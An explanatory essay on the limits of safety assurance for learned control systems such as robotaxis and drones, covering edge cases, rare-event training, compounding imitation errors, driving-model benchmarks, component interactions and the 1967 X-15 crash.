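# Edge cases and unrecognised interactions as limits on the assurance of learned control systems

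## What does it mean to assure a learned control system?

A learned control system controls a physical machine, such as a robotaxi, a drone or an aircraft, using behaviour learned from data. Assuring such a system means giving people justified confidence, through argument and evidence, that it is acceptably safe. This is hard because training and testing may never have included some rare situations, and because components, people and surroundings may affect one another in ways nobody anticipated. How much these problems weaken a safety claim depends on exactly what is claimed and on how the machine works.

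### The control loop

A drone that has to hover two metres above the ground reads a height sensor and an accelerometer. It uses these noisy readings to estimate its state, meaning its height and how fast it is rising or sinking, and then chooses a motor speed. Engineers call this a closed loop because the controller's actions change the state it senses next. A poor choice may therefore carry the drone into a state from which no good choice remains.

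Written out, the loop is

x′ = f(x, u, w), with u = π(x̂).

Here x is the drone's present state, x̂ its estimate of that state, u the action, w what the surroundings do in the meantime (such as a gust of wind), and x′ the resulting state. The controller is π. An engineer can write π by hand, with one line that raises the motor speed in proportion to how far the drone is below its target height and another that damps the climb. In a learned controller, π comes from fitting to data, such as recordings of skilled pilots, or from trial and error. It is usually a neural network, a very large formula. Training adjusts its parameters, the numbers in the formula, until it produces good actions on the examples.

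One advantage of the hand-written version is traceability, on which aviation relies heavily. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) describes how it works under DO-178C, the guidance for airborne software. Each requirement must be traceable to the lines of code that implement it, the tests of those lines, and the test results. Code must also be traceable back to a requirement, so that reviewers can spot any code that no requirement calls for. A reviewer who wonders why the drone speeds up below two metres can find the line responsible.

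A neural network has no such line from requirement to code. The model may have millions of parameters, and different inputs use different subsets of them. The parameters get their values from examples, so tracing one to a requirement would mean tracing the data first. Durand and colleagues instead treat the network as a black box and estimate the probability that the learned part fails across its stated conditions of use. Their test case is a camera system that helps an aircraft land. Its network does not operate the controls directly, and conventional software bounds and monitors the network's output. This approach is sensible, but it relies on measured performance instead of a trace from requirement to code, which is a different kind of evidence.

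The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) traces the difficulty to the data that specify a learned component's correct behaviour. Nobody can collect data for every combination of inputs, such as every camera image paired with every laser scan of the same street, so the specification is always incomplete. Between the data points, safety depends on an assumption of smoothness, which is that an input between two familiar ones should get a response between the two familiar responses, but some learning algorithms do not reliably behave that way.

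### What a safety claim covers

A safety claim for a machine covers only its operational design domain, the stated conditions of road, weather, speed or airspace in which it is meant to work. ISO 21448 (International Organization for Standardization, 2022) includes in the domain conditions of the vehicle itself, such as its speed and what its sensors can perceive. A service might run only on motorways, by day and in good weather. A person or a component then has to detect when the service is leaving its domain, for example because fog is coming in. The National Academies point out that if a learned component does this, its errors become errors about where the domain ends.

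The developer makes a safety case for using the system within that domain. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A sound case for a car on paved roads may not hold for the same car on a farm track. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a United Nations forum built its first regulation for driverless vehicles around this idea in June 2026. The United Nations (2026) has since opened a six-month period for objections.

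An "acceptably" safe system can still carry some risk. ISO defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and a risk counts as unreasonable when society's moral concepts make it unacceptable in the context. After treating all known hazards, the developer has to argue in the safety case that the remaining risk is acceptable.

Many driverless vehicles also depend on remote assistance, meaning information or advice from a person elsewhere. The engineer Phil Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, gives the example of a traffic light whose colour the computer cannot identify. If the remote assistant misidentifies the colour, the vehicle has no realistic way to catch the mistake before it accelerates into a red light. ISO accordingly covers remote assistance in its standard wherever it can lead to a hazard, which makes the assistant part of the system that needs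 assuring.

### Edge cases

Engineers used the term "edge case" long before they trained cars to drive. In its older sense, an edge case is a problem that appears when one operating parameter is at its extreme, such as a loudspeaker distorting at full volume. A corner case requires several extremes at once, such as full volume and full bass in a humid room. If each of n parameters ranges between a minimum and a maximum, the permitted conditions form a box with 2ⁿ corners. Ten parameters give 1,024 corners, which a patient tester can still check. Testing only at the extremes assumes that a system that behaves well there will also behave well in the middle.

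Research on automated driving uses these terms more loosely. *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (2024), a survey, reports that a unified definition is hard to find, and it covers edge and corner cases together because the literature often uses the terms interchangeably. One proposal in the survey adds novelty as a criterion. E-scooters could count as an edge case when they first appeared in cities, although they were not at the extreme of any parameter and may not have been rare. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) stays closer to the older definition, treating edge cases as statistical outliers on the boundary of the operational design domain.

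For a system built from data, it makes more sense to define an edge case by the data. An edge case is then a situation under-represented in, or missing from, the data and tests used to build the system, including a new combination of familiar things. Koopman, whose definition is close to this one, imagines a car trained on dry days and on wet days. A frozen road lies far outside both groups of examples. A road that is still damp some time after rain lies between them, and the car may arbitrarily treat it as dry or as wet. The damp road is well within the normal operating range, where the older assumption was that the car would be safe.

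Combinations of familiar objects are harder still. Suppose a person stands with one hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross if they intend to, and drive on. If a road worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". Any good data set contains pedestrians, poles and stop signs, but Koopman argues that a system can see all of them many times without learning that the right action depends on whether the pole is fixed in the ground.

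Whether a situation is an edge case therefore depends on what the system was trained on. High-visibility vests are familiar to commuters, but they are an edge case for a car whose training routes avoided construction zones. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) formalises this by comparing the distribution of all possible driving situations with the distribution observed in training. Under that definition, a data point stops being a corner case once it joins the training set, which seems a little too simple. If a training set contains one picture of a flooded road and a million of dry ones, floods are present but still badly under-represented.

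Koopman also holds that whenever a vehicle without an equipment defect makes a mistake, it has by definition met an edge case. This definition is too broad. It includes failures that have little to do with sparse data, and it means that calling a situation an edge case no longer explains the mistake. Nor does a new situation always lead to a mistake, since a controller may respond well to something entirely new.

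### Unrecognised interactions

An unrecognised interaction is an effect that components, people or surroundings have on one another and that the safety analysis did not include. For example, a household may install a powerful extractor fan and a wood stove, both in working order, and find that the fan pulls the stove's smoke back down the chimney. The University of York's *Controlling interactions at the system-level*, which gives guidance for robotics and autonomous systems, warns that unsafe behaviour can emerge from interactions between elements even when each element meets its own requirements. *Controlling interactions with other systems*, also from York, extends the warning to whole machines that are each safe alone but have to work alongside others.

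ISO gives examples of interactions in cars: the parking brake may come on while the automated driving function is active, a driver may believe the function is on when it is off, and the optical properties of the windscreen may affect a camera that looks through it. These interactions are recognised, because they appear in a standard, and an engineer who has read it can design against them. An unrecognised interaction is one that a particular analysis has missed, much as an edge case is one that is missing from a particular dataset.

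One event can involve both an edge case and an unrecognised interaction. Koopman worries about a power cut across a city served by robotaxis. For each car, a junction with dead traffic lights may be an edge case. If many cars call for remote assistance at once, there may be too few people to answer, and each car's fallback fails because the others need it too. A test of one vehicle with one attentive assistant would never show this failure.

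### Four requirements

Complete assurance is the claim that no unacceptable behaviour remains anywhere in the operational design domain. In terms of the loop, this means that for every starting state x in the domain, and every sequence w of events in the surroundings that the domain allows, the loop never reaches an unacceptable state. The claim is hard to establish because it covers every case. One counterexample refutes it, and a long run of uneventful trips does not prove it, though such a run is evidence of how often failures occur.

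A developer who wanted to establish the claim would need four things.

1. A complete list of hazards. Otherwise "unacceptable" leaves out some way of hurting people.
2. A correct specification of what the machine should do in each situation. ISO's example of a gap is an uncommon road sign that nobody wrote into the specification, so that the system cannot process it properly.
3. A faithful model of the world. The function f and the range of w have to match what machines, people and weather really do.
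4. Evidence, from tests or from proof, that covers the whole domain.

The National Academies similarly observe that safety analysis depends on correct and complete knowledge of the system and its constraints. Someone might come close to having that knowledge for a drone flying in a netted cage. But the Academies would call a city street an open world, where new kinds of objects and vehicles appear even while the system is inside its domain.

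An edge case first breaks the fourth requirement, because the evidence does not cover it. Since data serve as the specification for a learned component, the same gap usually breaks the second requirement too. In the case of the road worker with the stop sign, the car lacked enough examples to tell a held pole from a planted one. The hazard of driving into roadworks had presumably been identified, and the simulator's laws of motion were correct.

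An unrecognised interaction breaks the first and third requirements. The tests of the fan and the stove were sound, but nobody's model of the house connected the two through the air pressure in the kitchen, so nobody listed smoke in the living room as a hazard of buying a fan. The missing connection also weakens the evidence, which may cover every condition in the model but not the effect of the fan on the stove. More tests of the same kind would only confirm that each part works on its own.

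These requirements can overlap. A new type of vehicle on the road may be missing from the data, the model and the list of hazards at once. It is still useful to identify which requirement failed in each case, because a developer fixes sparse data differently from a missing link in the analysis.

### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 26262, the earlier standard for cars, covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448 covers systems that behave dangerously without such a fault, because the specification was incomplete or the technology reached its limits. The danger arises when something in the surroundings triggers the weakness. In one of ISO's examples, an emergency braking system with no fault brakes on a motorway because it mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead. ISO adds that incomplete specifications and technological limits are particularly relevant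 to functions that use machine learning.

The standard sorts scenarios, which are sequences of scenes and events over time, by whether the developers know of them and whether they cause hazardous behaviour.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | The system copes, and the developers know it | The developers evaluate the risk and modify the function until the risk is acceptable |
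| **Unknown** | The system would cope, though nobody has checked | The developers look for such scenarios and estimate the risk from those they have not found |

"Known" means known to the people doing the analysis. Every school-crossing guard may know that a stop paddle hanging upside down at the guard's side means nothing to drivers, but the scenario can still belong in the bottom row if the analysts have not thought of it.

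*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes the standard's method as reducing the group of unknown hazardous scenarios until no unreasonable risk remains. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a literature review whose title uses the standard's abbreviation for "safety of the intended functionality", treats fewer hazardous scenarios as lower risk. However, Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, stress that the size of a group represents the number of scenarios in it, whereas risk also depends on how often each scenario occurs and how severe its outcome is. A team could fix many scenarios that would never have injured anyone and still miss a fatal one.

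Complete assurance is the claim that the unknown hazardous group is empty and that the developers have dealt with everything in the known hazardous group. Harmful edge cases and harmful interactions both start out in the unknown group. When someone finds one, it joins the known hazardous group, as a test if it is an edge case or as an entry in the hazard analysis if it is an interaction. The unknown hazardous group is hard to reason about because nobody can inspect its contents without making them known.

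As Reichenbächer and colleagues summarise the ISO standard, developers must argue with sufficient confidence that the residual risk from unknown hazardous scenarios meets a criterion fixed beforehand. They do not have to show that no such scenarios remain. Before release, they must also set up monitoring in the field, because previously unidentified hazards may emerge on the road and because traffic rules and surroundings change.

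## Why do learned controllers fail on rare inputs?

A learned controller tends to fail on rare inputs because training rewards good behaviour on average. For each example in the data, a loss measures how far the network's action is from a good one. Training adjusts the parameters to make the average loss as small as possible:

L(θ) = Σ p(x) ℓ(θ, x).

Here θ is the parameters, ℓ(θ, x) is the loss on input x, and p(x) is x's share of the data. The sum runs over all inputs. If the controller learns by trial and error, training maximises average reward instead, but common situations still count for more than rare ones.

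Suppose icy bridges make up a millionth of a self-driving car's training data, and the network's loss on them is 1,000, compared with a typical loss of 1. The bridges then add only 0.001 to the average loss, and training could reduce the average by as much with a 0.1% improvement on ordinary roads. A network that drives off icy bridges can therefore have almost the same average loss as one that handles them perfectly.

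### The curse of rarity

Training uses one batch of examples at a time instead of computing the average loss over all of them. For each batch, it calculates the gradient, which gives the direction to adjust each parameter to reduce the loss on that batch, and then updates the parameters. With 1,000 examples in a batch, about 999 in every 1,000 batches contain no icy bridge.

Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, state this as a theorem. They divide the data into safety-critical events and everything else, and assume that the gradients from everything else average to zero, so that only the critical events indicate which way the parameters should move. Each ordinary example still moves the parameters, however, and these movements cancel out only over a great many examples. If critical events have probability p, the variance of the gradient estimate is at least 1/p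 times what it would be if training excluded the ordinary examples' contributions. For one-in-a-million events, the variance is at least a million times larger, which makes the typical error at least a thousand times larger.

This growth is in inverse proportion to p. Liu and Feng describe it as exponential because they measure rarity as the number of zeros in 1/p.

The theorem also assumes that the size of a gradient does not depend on whether the example is critical. Liu and Feng argue that this is roughly true early in training, when the parameters are still close to random. Later, when the network fits ordinary driving well, ordinary examples produce only small gradients, and a rare example may produce a larger one. The network also learns things from ordinary driving that are useful in an emergency, such as what a pedestrian looks like. So I would not take the factor of a million literally,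 though the problem is real.

Training only on critical events would remove much of the noise, but somebody has to identify them first. In an earlier version of the paper, Liu and Feng (2022) point out that the data must include near misses as well as crashes, because near misses show how a crash can be avoided. The safer a car becomes, the fewer critical events it provides to learn from. Existing methods for unbalanced data can handle ratios of up to about a thousand to one, but in driving the ratio of ordinary to critical events often exceeds a million to one.

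### Four kinds of edge case

Koopman's examples cover four ways an input can be missing from the data. In each case, the network may be confident and wrong for a different reason.

A learned controller can fail on inputs that fall between clusters of its training data. If it learned to tell dry roads from wet ones without any examples of damp roads, training could have placed the boundary anywhere in the damp range. Nothing in training penalised a confident answer in that range, so the output may jump from "certainly dry" to "certainly wet" with hardly any doubt in between.

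A network still produces an output when an input is far outside its training data, such as a frozen road, and it computes its confidence with the same formula it uses for familiar inputs. If it gives shinier surfaces a higher score for "wet", it may score sheet ice higher than any wet road in the data and classify the ice as a wet road with very high confidence.

Some rare inputs are **legitimate but unsampled**. For example, a dry road can be slippery because of spilled oil or sand. The data are supposed to cover such ordinary conditions, but this one is so rare that they contain no example of it. Koopman compares this to studying a lottery by recording a million tickets. The record would probably contain no million-dollar prize, let alone the grand prize, which has odds of about 1 in 292 million. The network's confidence that a dry-looking road has grip is almost justified, because such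 roads nearly always do, but it is wrong when there is oil on the road.

Familiar objects can appear in a new combination, such as the road worker holding the stop sign. A check for strange objects would not flag this scene. If nearly every stop sign in the training data meant "stop, then go", the network has plenty of evidence for that response, even though it is wrong here.

More data can fix the first two fairly directly, since someone can film damp and frozen roads. It is harder to collect data on events nobody has seen, or on every combination of familiar things. Overconfidence also weakens the usual fallback of calling a remote assistant, because a high confidence score does not trigger a call even when the robotaxi's answer is wrong. Koopman regards the problem of detecting when a vehicle needs help as far from solved.

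### Small regions in large spaces

A failure can also hide in the middle of conditions that look well covered. Say that a drone's landing depends on six inputs: wind speed, wind direction, payload, battery charge, rate of descent and the slope of the pad. The controller fails only when each input falls within a particular band that spans 5% of its range. The failure region then fills

0.05⁶ ≈ 0.000000016

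of the input space, or about 1.6 parts in 100 million. If landings were spread evenly over the space, one in 64 million would hit the region, and a data set of a million landings would have about a 98% chance of missing it altogether. Testing all 64 corners would miss it too, unless every band happened to lie at an extreme.

This calculation assumes that the failure occurs only when all six conditions hold at once. If only wind speed and payload mattered, the region would fill one part in 400, and the failure would soon appear in the data. Real landings are also spread unevenly, so a drone based on a windy hillside might meet the bad combination far more often than the region's volume suggests.

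The wider problem is called the curse of dimensionality. Liu and Feng's earlier version gives the standard result that learning a function of d inputs to within an error of ε takes on the order of (1/ε)ᵈ evaluations if all you know about the function is that it changes gradually. A small camera image has about 50,000 pixels, so learning from images this way would be infeasible. Neural networks do much better in practice because they compress an image into a smaller set of useful features. But the data determine which features are useful, so training may discard one that matters only in rare cases, such as whether a pole touches the ground.

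### How feedback magnifies small errors

In a closed loop, the controller can also produce rare inputs itself, because small, common errors can lead it into rare states. In imitation learning, for example, a network learns to copy recordings of an expert. Good drivers seldom have two wheels on the verge, so their recordings contain few examples of getting back onto the road. A network that steers slightly wide ends up somewhat closer to the verge than the expert ever was. It is likely to steer less well there, which takes it closer still.

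Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how bad this can get. Suppose the controller errs with probability ε at each step, as long as it is in the states that the expert visits. A trip lasts T steps, and each step costs at most 1. The chance of a first error at some point in the trip is at most εT. After that error the controller may be in unfamiliar territory, where nothing limits its mistakes, so everything that remains of the trip could go wrong, at a cost of at most T. The expected extra cost is therefore at most

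εT × T = εT².

Suppose a car makes ten decisions a second for 100 seconds, so T is 1,000, and ε is one in 10,000. If errors had no effect on later inputs, we would expect 0.1 errors per trip, but the bound allows a cost of 100. This is a worst case, and many controllers recover from small slips. But we cannot tell whether a particular controller does from an error rate measured on the expert's recordings.

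Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon developed a correction in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). The learner drives, and the expert labels each state it reaches with the action the expert would have taken. The network trains again with these examples added, and the cycle repeats. The training data then include the learner's mistakes and how to recover from them. If the expert can recover from a single error with little added loss, the learner's added loss grows in proportion to the number of steps, T, instead of T². They tested the method on a kart-racing game and *Super Mario Bros.*, where a half-trained controller can do no harm. On a public road, someone would have to let a poor controller get into dangerous situations or simulate them convincingly.

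The quadratic bound applies when the controller picks from a list of separate actions. For actions that vary continuously, such as steering angles and motor speeds, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the machine itself is stable. The instability comes from the loop between the machine and an imperfect copy of the expert. An error that grows by 10% a step is 2.6 times as large after ten steps and nearly 14,000 times as large after a hundred.

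Expert data that cover enough of the possible states avoid the problem, and the same work has preliminary evidence that more complex controllers may avoid it too. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) takes as established that a better learning procedure alone cannot remove the exponential growth. It instead studies collecting exploratory data and having the controller commit to several actions at a time.

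### High scores with bad trajectories

Trial-and-error learning has less of this problem, since the controller trains on states that it reaches itself. But the controller can still fail persistently in ways that its average score doesn't show. In *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations* (2023), Cyranka, Church and Lessard looked for such failures in two simple benchmarks, swinging up and balancing a pendulum and doing the same with a pole on a moving cart. They compared deep networks with simplified copies, which were either small networks or short formulas that a person can read.

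On the pendulum, a deep network and a published formula performed equally well on average, scoring −149 and −150, where 0 is perfect. But when Cyranka and colleagues halved the simulator's time step, some of the formula's runs kept oscillating and never settled upright. The team then used interval arithmetic, which keeps track of every rounding error, to prove that such endless oscillations exist and are not artefacts of the computation. They proved the same for one of their own formulas at the original settings. A search for the worst runs of these formulas also found one that scored −9,870 over 1,000 steps, the same score as a pendulum that hangs straight down the whole time.

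The deep networks did much better. On the pendulum, the search found some poor runs but no stable oscillations. On the cart, the team proved that endless oscillations also occur with a deep network, though only small ones near the upright position. With a different time step and integration method, the search found a run in which the deep network performed disastrously. These are toy problems, and many of the worst runs required a change to the simulator, but halving a time step is a small change compared with moving from a simulator to a real street.

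### Do larger models handle rare cases better?

In those benchmarks, robustness increased with the number of parameters. This fits a common counterargument that much larger models will generalise to rare cases they have not seen. People, after all, learn to drive in under a hundred hours because they already know what ice, children and road workers are. Liu and Feng themselves list better generalisation as one of three possible remedies, alongside more rare-event data and fewer dangerous situations.

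Recent driving models are designed to use such knowledge. A vision-language-action model starts from a network pretrained on large amounts of text and images, then learns to turn camera images into a planned path. Like other end-to-end models, it has no separate hand-designed stages between sensing and driving.

The robotaxi company Waymo has released a data set for testing learned controllers in rare driving situations. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe how they searched one set of logs covering 6.4 million miles. Automatic filters kept about 0.1% of it, and human reviewers then kept about 30% of that. The data set contains 4,021 twenty-second segments of situations that make up less than 0.03% of driving. Experts rate three possible paths from 0 to 10 for a critical moment in each segment. A model gets the rating of the path that best matches its plan, minus a deduction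 for straying from that path, with a minimum score of 4.

In the 2025 results, a lightweight model without a language model scored 7.54. Three models built on the same family of language models scored 7.56, 7.74 and 7.99, so pretraining alone was evidently not decisive. In *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*, Seo and Joa (2026) reached 8.135 with Alpamayo 1.5, a model that writes out its reasoning before it plans a path, by adjusting how strongly the reasoning steers the path. *Poutine* (2025) reports that the paths the cars actually drove score 8.13, although on a different part of the data. The best models now score about as well as the logged driving on this measure, which is the best evidence for the reply.

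However, the measure is an average, so it has the same weakness as the training objective. Because the lowest possible score is 4, one disastrous plan among 1,505 test segments typically lowers the result by only a few thousandths of a point. Performance also varies with difficulty. The smaller model in *DriveMA* (2026) scores 8.06 overall but 7.25 on a hand-picked set of challenging scenes. The test also compares five-second plans without letting the model drive, so errors cannot compound.

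*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tested learned driving models in closed loop in a simulator. It paired 100 familiar routes with versions that differ in one respect, such as an animal crossing in place of a pedestrian. Across seven learned models, success rates fell by an average of 22.8% on the changed routes. The vision-language model SimLingo fell from 79% to 55%, a steeper drop than for several models without vision-language pretraining. A hand-written controller with full access to the simulator's data fell only from 97% to 95%, so the changed routes were drivable.

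When a wall blocked the road, in most cases with a picture of a road printed on it, the four strongest models fell from near-perfect scores to zero. One of them had a laser scanner that could measure the distance to the wall. Another model received the exact position of every object and still did very badly on fully blocked roads, so better perception would not have prevented this. A newer model, *BLUE* (2026), raised SimLingo's 55% to 59%.

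Reasoning does not seem to be the main obstacle in a basic emergency, though models may also need to reason better about what they see. *nuReasoning* (2026), a later data set of rare scenes, adds written reasoning that Waymo's lacks. To test basic emergencies, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *ReactBench-AD*, inserted a pedestrian or a stationary car into real driving scenes, directly in the vehicle's path, half a second to two seconds ahead. They changed only the pixels of the object and its shadow, so any difference in the plan must come from the object. Four of the six large models they tested hardly reacted to pedestrians at all. In the best result, 62% of the plans from Alpamayo 1.5, without Seo and Joa's adjustment, were unsafe when a standing pedestrian was two seconds away.

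For most of the inserted pedestrians, Alpamayo's written reasoning mentioned the person and called for slowing or stopping, but the planned path usually did not slow enough. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) finds the same gap between recognising a hazard and acting on it. Adding the missing constraint while the model was generating a path reduced the share of plans that ran into the obstacle from 58.1% to 14.5%. The model could plan a safe stop, but recognising the hazard did little to make it do so.

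Theodoridis and colleagues also compared successive training stages of one model, ReCogDrive, at low speeds. Its score on ordinary driving rose from 84.1 to 86.5 and then to 90.8. But seeing a stationary car two seconds ahead improved its rate of safe plans by 10.4 percentage points at the first stage, 4.9 at the second and 3.3 at the third. The first drop may be partly due to a change in the component that outputs the path. Still, this pattern is what we would expect if training on mostly uneventful data improves ordinary driving but weakens reactions that the data seldom require.

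Further trial and error would not easily have restored them. When the model generated 32 plans for each of 300 hazardous scenes, training would have reinforced a safe plan in only 1.3% of the scenes, because the model almost never braked hard enough to be rewarded.

Training the model on constructed examples of hard braking worked much better. The team trained only the part of the model that outputs the path, for 276 steps. Averaged over all objects and distances, the benefit of seeing the hazard rose from 0.5 to 41.4 percentage points, while the score on ordinary driving fell only from 86.2 to 86.0. The model also braked for animals, which were not in the new examples. In unaltered images of real stationary vehicles, with only the car's reported speed changed, the share of safe plans rose from 7% to 54%. Some of the remaining failures were unavoidable because half a second is too little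 time to stop.

So pretraining seems to supply useful knowledge, but the data still have to demonstrate the behaviour. *OpenLongTail* (2026) likewise reports that generated videos of rare events make driving models more robust in closed-loop simulation. Theodoridis and colleagues are hopeful because rare situations are endless but require relatively few behaviours, such as emergency braking. This argument is plausible for an obstacle in the road. It is less useful for the road worker's stop sign, because the car can already stop and go, and the difficulty is telling which the situation requires.

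## How do parts that work as designed combine into a failure?

Even if a learned controller handled every rare input correctly, the machine around it could still fail, just as an extractor fan and a wood stove can together let smoke into a house even when both work as designed.

### Two accounts of accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will have serious accidents even when everyone involved tries hard to be safe. In what he called a system accident, two or more failures interact in a way nobody anticipated. Such accidents are likely when a system has both interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that the parts affect one another along more paths than operators can follow. Tight coupling means that each event triggers the next so quickly that nobody has time to step in. The fan and the stove are loosely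 coupled, because someone can smell the smoke and open a window. A car at 45 miles an hour leaves much less time to step in, because it covers 20 metres every second.

Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they are very likely to happen at some point over years or decades, even if they are rare in any one year. Adding safety devices may not help, since each one is another part that can interact with the rest.

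In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), the engineer Nancy Leveson dropped Perrow's requirement that an accident begin with failures. She attributes accidents to inadequate control, meaning that nothing enforced a constraint that safety required, such as "the car does not move while a person is underneath it". The controller that should enforce the constraint may be a computer, a driver or a manager. Each needs a goal, a way to act, feedback, and a model of what it controls. When the model is wrong, a controller can do exactly what its designers intended and still cause harm. In terms of the control loop, the estimate x̂ no longer matches the state x, so π(x̂) is a good action for a state that the machine is not in.

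Perrow gives reasons to doubt that anyone can foresee every accident. Leveson's account is more useful to a designer, who can list the constraints and ask how each might go unenforced. It is also the basis for a method of hazard analysis.

### The assume-guarantee rule

Engineers have a rule for deciding when safe parts make a safe whole. They write a contract for each component, stating what it assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs if the assumption holds. For two components this gives

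A₁ ⇒ G₁ and A₂ ⇒ G₂.

Suppose component 1 feeds component 2. An engineer can infer that the pair is safe only if

G₁ ⇒ A₂,

meaning that whatever component 1 guarantees is enough to satisfy what component 2 assumes. Say that a braking controller stops a car half a metre short of any obstacle, provided that the reported distance is correct to within half a metre. The detector that feeds it guarantees distances to within two metres. Both components meet their own requirements, and the car can still hit the obstacle.

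In a closed loop the rule becomes circular. How hard the car brakes affects what its camera sees next, so A₁ also depends on G₂. Engineers can avoid this circularity by showing that both assumptions hold at the start, and that if both guarantees have held so far, both assumptions will hold at the next step. If either assumption fails at any step, the argument no longer applies to later steps.

The rule also covers only the effects written into the contracts. The stove's manual might guarantee a safe fire "given a working chimney" without mentioning fans. Unrecognised interactions often come from missing assumptions like this.

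### Why a learned component seldom has an exact guarantee

*Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Denney and Pai, 2020) cites Salay and Czarnecki's observation that if developers could write a specification for a problem, they might not need machine learning to solve it. Developers train a network to find pedestrians because nobody can state exactly which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian, and they cannot write down G₁ for the same reason.

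What they have instead is an average. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, define a network's generalisation error as

E = Σ 1{N(x) ≠ f(x)} O(x),

where N(x) is the network's answer, f(x) is the correct one, and O(x) is the probability of meeting input x in operation. The term 1{…} equals 1 when the network is wrong and 0 when it is right, so E is the chance of an error on a random input.

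Suppose E is one in 1,000 and the detector processes ten images a second. If a braking controller relies on every detection being correct, that assumption will fail every 100 seconds on average. The designers could weaken the assumption so that the controller tolerates isolated errors and fails only after ten in a row. If errors were independent, this would solve the problem, because the chance of any particular ten images all being wrong would be one in 10³⁰.

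But successive images show almost the same scene, so a network that misses a crouching pedestrian in one image will probably miss the same pedestrian in the next. If all the errors came in runs of ten, the average would still be one in 1,000, but a dangerous run would occur about every 17 minutes. The designers can't tell from the average whether the errors are scattered or come in runs. The average also depends on O, which changes when a robotaxi company moves to another city.

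Better accuracy would not remove the whole problem, because an accurate output can also be hazardous. In one example from Smith and colleagues, a network correctly measures the distance to lane markings that no longer apply because of roadworks, and the car steers into the neighbouring lane. In another, a drone has learned by trial and error to avoid collisions by banking left, which earns full reward in many situations. The rules of the air require two aircraft meeting head-on to bank right, so if the other aircraft's pilot follows the rule, both aircraft turn towards the same side. The drone might have avoided an aircraft that held its course, and the pilot would have avoided one that also followed the rule.

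This is why Bensalem and colleagues want analysts to examine the whole system as well as the network.

### Four ways for contracts to break

**Competing priorities** arise when two components have sensible goals that conflict. A drone may have one routine that turns it away from the edge of its permitted airspace and another that turns it away from birds. If a bird is on one side and the boundary is on the other, each routine may keep reversing the other's turns unless somebody has decided which takes precedence.

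A **change in one module can alter another's inputs** without either module failing. Suppose a team retrains a pedestrian detector to draw tighter boxes around people, and its test score improves. If another module estimates distance from box height, a box that is 5% shorter makes a pedestrian 40 metres away appear about 42 metres away, so the car brakes later.

**A person and a machine may each rely on the other.** If a car misses one hazard in 1,000 and an attentive supervisor would miss one in 100 of those, together they miss one in 100,000. But after many uneventful trips, the supervisor may stop watching closely and miss half of the hazards the car misses. Together they then miss one in 2,000, fifty times as many, even though the car has not changed.

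Components that look independent may also **share a resource or fail from a common cause**. Two computers can back each other up against many faults, but not against the loss of a shared power supply. Similarly, the robotaxis that all call for remote assistance during a power cut depend on the same service.

### The X-15 crash of 1967

On 15 November 1967, an X-15 rocket-powered research aircraft broke up in flight and its pilot, Major Michael Adams, died. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls it the only aerospace accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight controller.

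An adaptive controller changes its own settings in flight. This one adjusted the gain, which determines how far the control surfaces move to correct a given error. Engineers wrote the rule for adjusting the gain, so it was not a learned controller, but its settings at any moment depended on what had happened during the flight.

A simple model shows why the gain matters. Let e be the aircraft's deviation from the intended attitude, k the gain, and b the effect of the control surfaces, which grows as the air gets denser. Each correction leaves a deviation of

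e′ = (1 − kb)e.

With kb at 0.5, each correction halves the deviation. If the aircraft then descends into air where b is five times as large and k stays the same, kb is 2.5 and the multiplier is −1.5. Each correction now overshoots, leaving a deviation 1.5 times as large on the other side. Real control surfaces can move only so far and so fast, so the swings eventually settle into a sustained oscillation, called a limit cycle.

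Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, trace the accident to an experiment on the wingtip. One minute after launch, at about 90,000 feet, the motor of a measuring probe began to arc. The arcing disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. The data reaching the ground became erratic, and cockpit lights warned of malfunctions in a flight computer and the instruments.

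The warning lights were still on when Adams switched the main attitude display from its normal mode to a precision mode that pilots used only occasionally. The aircraft began to drift slowly to the right while Adams rocked its wings in a planned manoeuvre. The pitch and roll dampers, which suppress unwanted motion, then disengaged. People on the ground could see the erratic data and had heard about the warning lights. One of them reported that Adams seemed to have a control problem, but the flight controller kept telling Adams that the flight looked good.

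Just after the top of the climb, Adams took direct control of the small thrusters that steer the aircraft in very thin air. The evidence suggests that he read the display as if it were in its normal mode and that he forgot to disengage the adaptive controller. Less than a minute later the aircraft was spinning. It came out of the spin upside down in a steep dive. As the air thickened, the adaptive controller went into a limit cycle, swinging the control surfaces back and forth to their limits at 26 degrees a second, their maximum rate. After 17 seconds of this, the aircraft began to break up.

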